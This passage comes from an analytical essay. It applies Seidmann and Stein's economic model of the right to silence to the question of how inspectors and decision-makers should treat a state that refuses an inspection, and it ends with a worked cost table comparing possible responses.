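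One objection is that few suspects behave like this. In two American studies that Seidmann and Stein cite, only about 10% and 21% of suspects used the right to silence. They answer that many guilty suspects talk because they underestimate the risk that the police will catch them lying. That may be true, but guilty suspects who talk don't make innocent ones more credible. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, later reported that the best data fitted his formal version of the model but not its competitors.

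Another objection is that the right may free too many guilty people. In *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment*, Mialon (2005) finds that the right can improve social welfare only if juries are unduly harsh on defendants. Seidmann and Stein concede that in one version of their model, the harm from wrongful acquittals outweighs the benefit of wrongful convictions avoided, though a version with both serious and minor crimes gives the opposite result.

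Seidmann and Stein disagree with Hart and colleagues about adverse inferences largely because the suspects in their model can lie, while the professors in Hart and colleagues' model can only withhold evidence. Seidmann and Stein wouldn't extend the right to silence to a breath test for alcohol. A drunk driver can't make the machine give a sober reading, so testing drunk drivers doesn't make sober drivers' results less credible. Their view on documents depends on who selects them. A guilty person asked to find the documents could leave out the most incriminating pages. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of charges against Webster Hubbell because prosecutors had relied on him to find and assemble 13,120 pages that they hadn't known existed.

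A swab from a building that inspectors choose is like the breath test in being hard to falsify, provided that nobody has cleaned the building first. A request for "all documents about the programme" is more like the demand on Hubbell, because it relies on the inspected party to identify the documents and hand them over. Interviews and written declarations are even easier to falsify.

Several of Seidmann and Stein's conditions hold between states. An inspected state rarely knows everything in its accuser's intelligence files, the evidence is often of middling strength, and a compliant state may be unable to confirm a true account, as Iraq was in 2002. But the Soviet Union and Syria chose to give false explanations, so silence evidently didn't look safer to them. International bodies also usually require less proof than criminal courts, and a state under nuclear safeguards has agreed to cooperate,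 so it has no general right to refuse. The argument is therefore a reason to be cautious about punishing a state that won't give an account of its past, since punishment may produce a false account that makes other states' true ones less believable, but it doesn't justify excusing a state that refuses a sample.

### Choosing a response

A decision-maker can do nothing about a refusal, infer a violation from it, penalise it without inferring a violation, or ask for a less intrusive check. Suppose 18 violators and 8 compliant parties have refused an inspection, and wrongly finding a violation is four times as bad as missing one. The decision-maker could offer a narrower check that detects violations equally well, and infer a violation only if the party refuses again. In the table, 6 of the 8 compliant parties accept the narrower check.

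| Response | Wrongful findings | Missed violators | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no finding | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Infer a violation at once | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Offer the narrower check, which all violators refuse | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Offer a weaker check, which 6 violators accept and pass | 2 | 6 | 14 |

A party that also refuses the narrower offer is 90% likely to be a violator, which is above the 80% threshold. A somewhat weaker check is still worth offering, as long as fewer than 10 of the 18 violators can accept it and pass.

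A less intrusive check is therefore usually the best first response when a compliant party might be protecting a secret. It doesn't help a compliant party that has no proof to show, and it takes time. In the example, offering the check reduces the total harm by 10 compared with making no finding. Spread across the 18 violators, that is a little over half the harm of a missed violation each. If the delay would do more harm than that, for example because a state could finish a bomb in the meantime, the decision-maker should skip the offer.

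Penalising the refusal alone works best when the party had a clear duty to give access, had no good excuse for refusing, and would lose less by allowing the inspection than it would from the penalty. Most of the benefit comes from how parties respond to the next demand, so they need to know in advance what the penalty is and that it will end when they give access.

A decision-maker does best to infer a violation when the refusal and the independent evidence together pass the threshold and a less intrusive check isn't available in time. The IAEA came close to this in Syria, where it first offered inspection terms that would protect military secrets and later reached a conclusion from other evidence.
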